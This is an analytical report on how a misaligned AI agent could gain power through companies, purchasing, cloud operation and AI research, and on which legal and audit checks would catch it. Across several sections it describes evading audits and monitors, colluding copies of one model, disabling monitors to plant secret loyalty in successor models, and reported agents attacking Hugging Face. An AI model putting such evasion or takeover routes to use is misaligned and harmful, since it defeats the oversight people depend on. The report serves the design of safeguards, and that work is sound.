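*How to Count AIs* also argues that the law should influence AI systems directly, because an owner can't monitor every decision an agent makes. It treats agents' need for money and computing power, usually a reason to fear them, as a source of leverage. If an A-corp holds the resources its agents rely on and a court can take those resources away, even an agent that doesn't care about the law has a reason to obey it.

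In the proposal, this also answers the fear that legal standing would help a deceptive agent prepare to turn against people, because the state can see and confiscate what a registered company owns but not what an agent has hidden.

The article predicts that AI managers will give important permissions only to agents that share their goals, because a disloyal agent could waste the company's assets. A-corps that delegate badly would lose money and fail, and those that survived would each pursue a coherent set of goals. This would make them easier to deter, but their goals might not be their owners'. A misaligned manager would have the same reason to exclude agents that didn't share its aims, including any that might report it or refuse to cooperate, like the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

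### Would a misaligned agent choose the visible route?

Confiscation works only on assets the state can find, and a misaligned agent could avoid A-corps by staying in its employer's cloud account or using an LLC with a human owner. *How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary adoption would not be enough, so it relies on legal mandates at points that most agents must pass through, such as access to American markets and computing power. For example, a cloud provider might refuse to serve an AI agent without a certificate.

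Such a mandate would stop an agent that openly presented itself as an AI customer. It would be less effective against the logistics firm's purchasing agent, which orders computing in the name of an established haulier. The cloud provider would see a normal customer with a long payment history. To enforce the rule, the provider would need to know whether a person at the firm had made the decision or had only approved the agent's summary.

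The threat of confiscation is also a weaker deterrent when copies of a model share a goal. The article argues that its approach works whether or not an agent cares about its copies, as long as the copies are inside the same A-corp. Suppose one misaligned model runs 100 A-corps, each worth $1 million. If one breaks the law to benefit the rest and a court takes everything it owns, the group loses 1% of its assets. A court could freeze all 100 companies, but it would need evidence that the agents were working together, and 99 of the companies would have owners who had done nothing wrong.

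An agent also has less to lose from a penalty if it expects its company to close soon. Each AIC in Delaware's trial would have to tell its business partners the exact date the test is due to end, so the agent would know when the threat of losing the company was about to become ineffective. The state could counter this by requiring a larger cash reserve near the end of a test, although the reserve belongs to the owner and a misaligned agent might not mind losing it.

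Some misaligned agents would register openly, because a company would give them the lasting identity that LoPucki describes. As long as a patient agent obeyed every rule while its company grew, a court would have no grounds to confiscate anything. Officials would know how much the company owned, which would help them judge the danger. But registration wouldn't show them whether the manager was misaligned before it acted.

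The premise is therefore most convincing for agents that break ordinary rules for profit, like those that formed cartels in Andon's simulated markets. They have assets to lose and may not be trying to hide. For an agent with a lasting goal of its own, a special legal form would help mainly if the law also blocked the ways it could operate in secret.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho took the opposite approach in 2022, with a law providing that artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its general statutory definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, land or bodies of water. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about granting personhood to rivers and animals as to software.

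These laws don't directly apply to software that controls a human-owned company or Bayern's memberless LLC, because the company is the legal person and the software doesn't need to be one. Even Delaware's AIC would own its property as a company, although the June draft counts an AI agent as a "person" where its provisions refer to the manager. A Utah court might refuse to recognise the agent's limited status as a person and still accept that the AIC existed.

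Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by barring AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the legislative session ends in December 2026. If enacted, it would conflict with the AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent. Its effect on companies formed elsewhere would be less certain, because the law of the state where a company is formed usually governs who may manage it.

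A ban on AI managers would be easy to evade. A person could hold the title of manager and sign whatever the agent prepared. Or, as Bayern suggests, a founder could use an operating agreement to give a program control without giving it any official position.

A law would cover this kind of control only if it applied to whoever actually makes the decisions, regardless of title. It could require a named person to review certain transactions, but the manager who approves 400 orders a day would comply with that rule. Alternatively, a state could make owners fully liable for what their software does, whichever type of company they use. Owners would then have a strong reason to find out what the agent was doing, but some useful businesses would never start, and the rule would not help against a company with no owner left to sue.

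## Would the checks that catch dishonest people catch an AI agent?

A sceptic can argue that a misaligned purchasing agent is just another disloyal employee, and that institutions have had centuries of practice in dealing with those. Some buyers take bribes and some clerks steal, but most employers survive because they audit accounts, divide sensitive jobs among several people, and dismiss or sue those they catch. Banks also check who is behind a company before they open an account for it.

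### AI as a normal technology

The fullest version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed society. They contrast this view with utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). The paper's outline lists misalignment alongside accidents, arms races and misuse, and argues that people who see AI as normal will choose very different safeguards from people who see it as humanlike.

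How quickly firms give agents control matters to the argument. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and people adopting and adapting to those products. He sees a big gap between models and products. If he is right, the logistics firm would probably try its agent on a few tyre orders, find its faults and adjust its controls long before giving it the whole budget.

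A course page from Aalborg University summarises the essay as arguing that AI's effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control. The essay's outline is more cautious and recommends that policymakers reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to catastrophic risks. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, and warned that readers who had moved towards it because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't by themselves refute the thesis, because it concerns how society adopts AI as well as what AI can do.

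Slow adoption protects a haulier better than it protects an AI company, which can use a model as soon as it has built one. For example, OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says that society was once predicted to reject autonomous agents until somebody could credibly make them safe, and that this has not happened. It also says that assuming the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence is naive. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. But their case also depends on how well the existing checks work, and there is a long record of how well they work on people.

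### How employers catch dishonest staff

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members worked on in 143 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it and cost the employer $104,000. One in five frauds cost at least $1 million. In transportation and warehousing, the logistics firm's industry, the median loss was $200,000.

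Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15% and reviews by managers 13%. No other method exposed more than 5%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. Employers therefore depend heavily on somebody noticing a problem and deciding to report it.

Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of eight months and cost $50,000, while those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. An AI agent with a clerk's title but an executive's access might cause losses closer to $475,000.

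Employers that used surprise audits had a median fraud loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for those that did not, and they detected the fraud in eight months instead of 16. This doesn't prove that the audits made the difference, because employers that use them may also be more careful in other ways. The figures also cover only discovered frauds, and undiscovered ones may last much longer.

This record partly supports the sceptic. Employers do catch many dishonest people and limit what they take, but a typical fraudster operates for a year before being caught. That might be long enough for a misaligned agent to move its gains into another company, and catching the agent would then no longer recover them.

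### Auditing 10,000 orders

Random audits seem well suited to an agent that places thousands of orders. Suppose a government agency's AI agent places 10,000 orders a year and steers 200 of them to suppliers that serve its own goal. Auditors choose 1% of the orders, or 100, at random. Each order has a 98% chance of not being steered, so the chance that the sample contains no steered orders is about 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and the chance that it contains at least one is about 87%.

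The auditor may still not recognise a steered order, because it may have gone to a real supplier at a normal price and the goods may have arrived on time. If she recognises one steered order in ten, each order she audits has only a 0.2% chance of exposing the agent. Her chance of catching at least one in 100 audited orders falls to 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. At that rate, the agent would have a better than even chance of going undetected for three years.

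She could compensate by auditing about 1,000 orders, but only if each steered order gives her a separate chance to notice something. If the agent steers every order in the same way, more audits won't help her unless she knows what to look for. If there is a one in ten chance that she does, auditing 100 orders exposes the agent with a probability of about 9%, and auditing every order raises this only to 10%.

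| What the auditor can recognise | 100 orders audited | 1,000 orders audited | All 10,000 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every steered order | 87% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| One steered order in ten, independently | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| All of them or none, with a one in ten chance of all | 9% | 10% | 10% |

In the last case, the agency would gain more from a second auditor who looks for different things than from a larger sample.

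### Checks that weaken

An AI agent gives its colleagues fewer warning signs to notice. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters displayed at least one behavioural warning sign, and that the signs with the highest median losses include an unusually close relationship with a supplier or customer and a refusal to take holidays. The holiday sign would not help to catch an AI agent, because nobody expects software to take holidays. As agents replace staff, fewer employees will also be in a position to send the tips that expose many frauds. Customers and suppliers could still complain, so an easy way for losing bidders to report their suspicions would become more valuable.

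Dividing a job among several workers is also a weaker safeguard if they are all copies of one model. A dishonest buyer who needs an accomplice has to approach somebody who might report him. That risk is worth keeping, because frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person. If the agent that orders the tyres and the agent that confirms their delivery run on the same model, they may already share an unintended goal, so the first would not need to recruit the second.

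Punishment deters only those with something to lose. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators and reported 54% of the cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those reports led to a conviction. An AI agent has no wages or liberty to lose. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls fear of personal liability one of the most powerful constraints on lawless behaviour in humans. It says that if a loyal AI agent isn't designed to follow the law, its main reason to obey would be to keep its user out of trouble. A misaligned agent might not have even that reason.

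When there is no person to punish, victims may also have no one to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who fakes a doctor's note to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Under American law, the prisoner can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue it because it is not a person. The medical staff would not be liable either, because the agent deceived them, and in some states the government would be immune.

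Companies remain easier to sue than AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Such lawsuits can make a developer more careful even though they pose no threat to its agents, but they are less useful against a defendant with little money.

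### Bank identity checks

Before opening an account for a company, a bank normally has to find out which people own or control it and verify their identities. This check matters more in the United States now that companies formed there no longer report their owners to the Treasury. The check is a serious obstacle for an AI agent trying to use a company with no human owner.

The check is much less effective against an agent that already has a job. The logistics firm's bank verified the firm years ago, so when the agent orders a payment, the bank sees an established customer paying a supplier. A company with a real but inattentive owner could also pass the check. Banks watch for unusual payments after they open an account, but mainly to detect crimes such as fraud and money laundering. A bank has little reason to question a logistics firm's payment for cloud computing, and it can't tell whether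 the firm needed the computing.

### Checks that strengthen

An employer can record everything an AI agent reads and writes at work and give a copy of the agent the same decision a thousand times, which it could never do with a person. To test for favouritism, the agency could give a copy last year's orders with the suppliers' names exchanged and see whether the choices followed the names. This could reveal a bias across many orders even if no single order looked wrong. Language models change their choices for trivial reasons, such as the order of the options, so the agency would have to repeat the test often enough to separate a real preference from noise.

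An agent's written reasoning can also help investigators. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could use it as evidence of what the agent knew or intended, like a person's written explanation of their actions. But they warn that the reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached a decision, so the absence of incriminating reasoning is weak evidence of innocence. Records are more trustworthy when the agent can't alter them.

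The threat of dismissal may not deter an AI agent, but removing an agent can be more effective than dismissing a person. A dishonest buyer who is dismissed may find a similar job elsewhere, whereas a developer that withdraws a faulty model can remove it from every organisation that uses it through the developer's service. The logistics firm can switch off its own agent only if somebody else can order fuel the next morning, so it would need to keep staff or a second system ready to take over.

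Withdrawing a model from other organisations also depends on the first victim reporting the problem. In nearly half of the cases in ACFE's study, the employer did not report the case to law enforcement, and fear of bad publicity was one of the reasons.

Small employers may benefit least. Only 16% of those with fewer than 100 employees carried out surprise audits, compared with 52% of larger ones, and 17% proactively monitored their data, compared with 58%. Software could make both checks cheaper, but a small firm would still need someone to run them.

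### Limits, approvals and a second model

A spending limit works even if nobody notices anything wrong. If the agency's agent can't place an order above €5,000, its 200 steered orders are worth at most €1 million a year, and a 1% overcharge would yield no more than €10,000. Capping annual purchases from any new supplier would also limit the sales a favoured supplier gains, although it would delay some honest purchases.

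Human approval is most useful for acts that are hard to undo, such as signing a five-year contract, paying into a new account or forming a company. The logistics firm's manager can properly examine only 20 orders a day, so a rule that sent her just the 15 hardest to reverse would leave her time to examine each one. The rule should depend on facts that the agent doesn't supply. For example, the finance department can check for itself whether it has paid an account before.

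Some employers rotate jobs or make staff take holidays, which gives someone else a chance to examine their work. These employers had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those without such a policy, according to ACFE. Only 27% of employers had one. A stand-in may discover that a supplier expects unusual treatment or that an invoice has no matching delivery. A firm that uses an AI agent for buying could have a different developer's model take over for two weeks a year, at much less cost than covering for a human employee.

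In everyday review, too, a reviewer that is a copy of the agent's model may share the agent's goal or overlook the same orders, as in the last row of the table. A different model is a better reviewer but may not be fully independent, since the two can share a bias that people lack, such as the preference for AI-written product descriptions. For the most important purchases, it would therefore be safer to include at least one human reviewer with time to read the original bids.

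### Identifiers for agents

An identifier links an AI agent to the person or organisation responsible for it. Blycha and colleagues explain that existing login systems can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had the right to give it that authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person, with rules that computers check as the agent acts and a way to revoke its authority. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents.

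Like the certificates proposed for A-corps, registration would help investigators find the responsible company. If the registry also recorded which model each agent used, officials could warn the other agencies when one discovered a fault. But the logistics firm's misaligned agent could have a valid identifier.

Blycha and colleagues believe, without giving figures, that most organisations already have unapproved agents in use, often without their directors' knowledge. A registry would miss those agents unless other organisations refused to deal with unregistered agents. Blycha and colleagues designed the proposal themselves, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions.

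### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give AI agents duties of their own and, at least where the stakes are high, require that they be designed to follow those duties. They think governments should not rely mainly on punishing crimes afterwards, because an agent's crimes may be hard to detect, a company may have too little money to pay, and immunity rules often protect the state. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even from its user. O'Keefe and colleagues call one that would obey an "AI henchman".

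They are firmest about government, where they would require an agent to pass a test of how well it follows the law before it took a post with power over people's lives or liberty. They compare this with existing rules that keep people with certain criminal convictions out of sensitive jobs. They are less sure about requiring approval for agents in private companies, because it could hinder innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

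They also suggest that contract law should let a person cancel a bad contract if a lawless agent led them into it. This would target the conversion link directly, because the agent could lose its gains even if nobody could punish it. The victim would still have to discover the deception and find whatever had already been transferred.

Using law as the standard would spare developers from choosing an agent's values themselves. Statutes are public, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. But many offences depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that intent is hard to apply to software. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest asking what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected to happen. They also worry that if every agent followed the courts, one judge's new interpretation could change how all of them behave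 at once.

The greater difficulty for the hybrid pathway is that making an agent follow the law is itself an alignment problem. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that designing AI systems to reliably obey any particular set of constraints is difficult. They worry mainly about an agent that is too loyal to a bad user, whereas a misaligned agent is disloyal and may have reason to behave well during a test. A test would be better at excluding agents that break the law carelessly than agents that break it selectively. By May 2026, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), were describing law-following agents as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

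Even an agent that obeyed every law could gain resources for an unintended goal, because many of the choices that would help it are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that actions that are harmless when people take them may become harmful when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or scale. A human buyer who slightly prefers one software supplier affects a single firm, but if one model with the same preference did the buying for 10,000 firms, the supplier could become dominant without any agent breaking the law.

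## Which institutional footholds would matter most?

Surprise audits, second reviewers and spending limits would do the most good in the positions that could give a misaligned agent the most power. These checks cost money, so few institutions will apply all of them to every AI agent they use. In a year of deceiving its employer, a purchasing agent might gain some surplus computing power, while a research agent at an AI company might change how the company's next model behaves.

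### Five criteria

Resources are what the agent could direct from the position, such as money, computing power or legal authority. Conversion is how readily those resources turn into other kinds of power. Cash converts easily because almost everyone accepts it, while a building permit is useful only to someone who wants to build. Reach is the number of institutions that one model could affect through the position, either because many of them use copies of the model or because they all depend on a single copy. Removal is how hard it would be to remove the agent and undo what it did there. Concealment is how long the agent could misuse the position before anyone noticed.

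The scores below are the author's judgement of how much each position would help a misaligned agent, from 1 (little) to 5 (a great deal). The author assumes that the agent already holds the position and has as much discretion as a busy employer might allow, so the scores don't reflect how likely anyone is to appoint it.

| Position | Resources | Conversion | Reach | Removal | Concealment | Sum | Product |
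|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research inside an AI developer | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 21 | 1,200 |
| Cloud and data-centre operation | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 720 |
| Military and security systems | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 200 |
| Purchasing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 288 |
| Company registries and regulators | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 216 |
| Bank or treasury management | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 160 |
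| A small AI-run company | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 72 |

### Reasons for the scores

A research agent inside an AI developer scores 4 for resources, because experiments use a lot of computing power but the company allots it to particular projects. Conversion scores 5 because the next model will fill positions elsewhere, and reach scores 5 because those positions will be in many kinds of institution. Removal scores 4 because the company can switch the agent off quickly but may then have to retrain every model whose training the agent altered. Concealment scores 3 because developers can record everything their agents do but have trouble finding people with time to read the records.

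An agent that runs a cloud company's data centres decides which jobs run on which machines, and it may also keep the records of which machines are in use. Suppose the company has 100,000 AI chips and the agent falsely lists one in a thousand as faulty. At a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip per hour, those 100 chips are worth about $1.75 million a year. In the earlier example, the logistics firm's agent could overpay a favoured supplier by only about €50,000 a year, and it would still have to turn that money into computing power. The data-centre agent therefore scores 5 for resources and 4 for conversion. Conversion is not 5 because computing power gives the agent no legal authority. Reach is 4 because many organisations rely on the same operator. Removal is 3 because staff could cut the power, but doing so would also interrupt customers' services. Concealment is only 3 because customers check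 their bills and engineers inspect broken chips.

Military systems score 5 for resources. They also score 5 for removal, because an agent that controlled armed force could stop people from removing it. Conversion scores 4, because force can seize property but is a poor way to run an economy. Reach scores only 1, because rival states guard their own systems. Concealment scores 2, because an agent might prepare in secret but everyone would notice a coup.

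Purchasing budgets can be large, but contracts and limits constrain the spending, and the agent can benefit only through a supplier, so resources and conversion both score 3. Reach scores 4 because one model could do the buying for thousands of firms. Removal scores 2 because a firm can usually replace its purchasing agent. Concealment scores 4 because an order the agent has steered can look like any other.

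A registry or regulator scores 2 for resources because it controls little money, though it can recognise a company or grant a permit. Conversion scores 3 because these favours help only an agent with a business that can use them. Reach scores 3 because each office affects every company it supervises, but governments choose their systems separately. Removal scores 3 because permits and rules outlast the agent that wrote them, and concealment scores 4 because nobody appeals against an undeserved favour.

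Bank and treasury agents handle the most money (a score of 5) and can spend it on almost anything (4). But a treasury agent controls only one organisation's accounts (reach 2). Its employer can block its access and sometimes recover a payment (removal 2), and staff check the balances against other records every day (concealment 2).

The small AI-run company has the least money (resources 1). It can make contracts in its own name, but most of its revenue goes to suppliers (conversion 3). Copies of the agent could run more companies, but each would have to find customers (reach 2). An inattentive or missing owner makes removal hard (4). Few people read the accounts, but the bank and the tax authority may ask questions (concealment 3).

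### Adding the scores and multiplying them

Military systems rank third when the scores are added, because their high scores for resources and resistance to removal make up for a reach of 1. Multiplying the scores moves them to fifth, behind purchasing and registries, because a single low score greatly lowers the result. Multiplying fits the five links better, since an agent that fails at any link gains no lasting power. Adding may fit military power better, because an agent that controlled a powerful state's weapons might not need a position in any other institution.

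The AI developer ranks first, the cloud operator second and the small company last by both methods. That agreement depends partly on the scores. If the developer's monitoring were good enough to lower its concealment score to 1, the developer would tie with the cloud operator on the sum but trail it by 400 to 720 on the product. If institutions spread their work across many developers' models and the developer's reach score fell to 3, the two positions would tie by both methods.

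Only two comparisons hold however the criteria are weighted. The developer scores at least as high as the small company on every criterion, and the cloud operator scores at least as high as the bank. The products of the scores also don't show how many times more dangerous one position is than another, because a large bank may handle a million times as much money as a vending business, but the scale allows only a fivefold difference.

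### Why some forecasters put the AI developer first

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that uses AI agents to build better ones. In one of its two endings, the systems are misaligned and no human controls them. The group's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* starts from the same company, but in this scenario the chief executive takes power.

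In the later scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive fears the government will push him aside. By mid-2027 a model called Agent-3 runs most of the company's software research, and he has private access to a version that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. This version works out that it could make all of the company's models secretly loyal to him if somebody disabled some monitors and gave it access to certain databases and computers. He gets the missing permissions from a few compliant employees by pretending to investigate spies. Copies of Agent-3 then train the company's models on altered data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules while serving him.

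The government soon creates an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access, but too late to make much difference. Agent-4 passes its loyalty to him on to Agent-5, which advises the committee, runs in the former rivals' data centres and writes code for autonomous weapons. The president keeps formal authority, but the chief executive makes the decisions. The agents don't have to corrupt each institution separately to gain these positions, because the training was changed first. This is the strongest reason to give the developer the top score for conversion.

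The scenario is about a human plot, and it assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend but that nobody can confidently check which goals a system has. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the tension between these assumptions. It notes that an AI loyal to the executive would look basically the same from outside as one that was exploiting him and would later turn on him. The second case would be a hybrid pathway, in which the executive supplies permissions that the agent could not get for itself.

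Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. These are guesses about human ambition and don't measure how often a misaligned agent would succeed from the same position.

Such an agent would also have to reliably pass its goal on to other models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists sabotaged alignment experiments and poisoned training among the dangers of automating AI research. The AI Futures Project mentions subliminal learning as a possible method, in which one model passes some of its preferences to another through training data that looks unrelated to them. This works only if both models come from the same base model, and it may be too weak to instill a lasting loyalty.

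Even a small chance of losing a goal at each handover would add up. If a goal had a 90% chance of surviving each handover, it would have about a 48% chance of surviving seven. At 99% per handover, the chance would be about 93%. An agent that copied its goal unreliably could therefore lose its influence within a few handovers, even if nobody caught it.

### How much of the research AI does at Anthropic

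Anthropic has published the most direct figure on how far AI already occupies this position. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from the company's R&D Automation Index, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. "Leads" means AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction. Anthropic says Claude has not reached full autonomy in any part of the work it measured.

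Anthropic built the index by examining internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced. The 26% figure also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. A misaligned agent that chose training data or wrote safety tests could do far more damage than one that led a larger share of routine engineering.

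Supervision of these agents is mostly automatic. About 30,000 of them were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, after which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic's staff therefore see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, while the logistics firm's overworked manager examines one order in 20. This may still be good supervision if the monitors choose well, but the staff depend on them to do so. Human review is now also the bottleneck in Anthropic's coding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

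METR, an outside group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and measured its speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly by assisting researchers who remained in control, and saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests that speeding up a researcher's tasks does not speed up the whole company nearly as much, though the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews.

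Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the evidence would have helped other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders know even less about other companies. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

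Anthropic's own judgement shifted within days. On 10 November it told investors it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), bases this on what the company expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

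On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that new frontier models would wait 14 days before helping to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post. He said models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to soon. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. At that rate, a model could still work on its immediate successor after a 14-day wait, but often not after 60 to 90 days. The longer wait would also give people more time to look for an unintended goal before the model could pass it on to later models.

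Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The Straits Times doesn't report how serious the issues were, but an agent working inside the company would have been well placed to find and exploit them.

### Is one company far enough ahead?

The chief-executive scenario gives OpenBrain a lead of three to six months. Public rankings in 2026 look much closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means voters would prefer the top model to the fourth about 53% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber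 Model* reports that the lead on another index changed again in November, when a Claude model passed one of Google's.

These rankings cover released models, but the acceleration METR measured came from models that Anthropic had kept for its own use. Unreleased models could therefore put a company further ahead of its rivals, or further behind them, than the rankings show. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, and suggests that simple extrapolation puts fully self-directed AI improvement less than a year away. ("RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR did not see significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, but Anthropic removed much of that analysis, so readers cannot fully check the main reason for the extrapolation.

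Even in a close race, a misaligned research agent at one of four equal companies could influence a model that thousands of institutions use. But rival companies' models could examine its successor, and customers could leave if they found something wrong.

### Companies, or many positions at once

People who rank the footholds differently often disagree about how fast AI will advance. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's research pulls ahead within months, although the group thinks the main dynamics would also apply to slower timelines. If progress were slower, researchers would have longer to examine each model and competitors would have longer to catch up, so the developer's score for removal would fall.

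LoPucki's argument about companies with a lasting legal identity assumes software that can support itself and enough time for companies to gain money and spread to other jurisdictions. It doesn't require a sudden jump in AI research, and very rapid progress could even hurt such a company. If its agent ran on a model that became obsolete within months, the company would lose customers to competitors with newer models. It could switch to a newer model, but that model might not share the old one's goal, in which case the company would survive but stop pursuing that goal.

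"Gradual Disempowerment" describes people losing influence as AI takes over positions throughout the economy and the state, so no single foothold has to be decisive. For this to happen, AI would have to keep improving until it can do most of the work institutions now rely on people for. It doesn't require one developer to pull ahead, and a slower transition might provoke less resistance. If progress stopped at today's level, this account would be weaker, as would the other two.

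Hadshar describes three ways people might use AI to seize power: taking over existing institutions, building enormous private wealth, and interfering with what everyone else knows. The experts she consulted disagreed about which matters most. She is especially worried about combinations, since wealth buys political influence and control of information makes both wealth and influence easier to keep. She also acknowledges that runaway progress in AI research might never happen, or might end soon enough for competitors to catch up.

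### One model in many institutions

The table treats each position separately, but copies of one model may hold several of them at once. A diverted payment might pass a purchasing agent, a supplier's billing agent, a bank's monitoring agent and an auditor's agent. None of these positions ranks near the top of the table, but together they would cover the whole transaction. If each agent had an independent 50% chance of missing the problem, the payment would get past all four about 6% of the time. If all four ran on the same misaligned model and recognised the payment's purpose, they could let it through every time.

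Programming has the clearest figures on how concentrated the use of AI agents can become. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) traced 136.1 million public code contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to particular AI coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code produced 77% of them, and the top three products produced 91%. The count exaggerates some differences because it measures products in different units. For example, it counts OpenAI's Codex by proposed sets of changes, each of which can contain several of the smaller units used for other products. Claude Code's share of all public contributions to GitHub, including those made by people, is much smaller, at 4.5% according to The Next Web. Developers also replace the model inside a coding product several times a year, so a product's share is not the share of a single model.

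Errors are harder to average out when an institution relies on many copies of one model. If it averages numerical estimates from n reviewers, and each pair of reviewers has errors with correlation ρ, the result is only as reliable as an average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. A hundred reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1. Adding more copies of a model therefore does little to correct a mistake that comes from its training.

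There is good evidence that AI systems share errors, at least when those errors are biases. Even different models can share a bias, such as the preference for AI-written product descriptions. The attack on Hugging Face is more serious, but those agents were in contact with one another, so their similar behaviour doesn't show how often copies would make the same choice separately.

Copies of a model can also make the same error without sharing a goal. A shared model becomes an especially powerful foothold only if it has an unintended goal strong enough to override the instructions its copies receive in many different jobs. No known incident has shown such a goal.

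A second opinion from another AI system may also come from the same source as the first. In Hadshar's merger scenario, citizens ask their personal AI advisers about the deal, but most of these advisers are weaker versions of the merging companies' own models and argue for the merger. A minister, a journalist and a judge might each consult a different product without knowing that all three run on the same model.

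Wide reach also makes the agent easier to catch. If a model did the buying for 10,000 firms and each sent €5 million a year to a company the agent controlled, that company would receive €50 billion a year, which would not go unnoticed. The agent would have to spread the orders over many suppliers, and would need to control many of them to benefit. Each additional firm could also discover the scheme. If every firm had a 0.01% chance a year of finding and reporting it, and the chances were independent, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of the 10,000 would report it in a given year. At 0.1% per firm, discovery would be almost certain.

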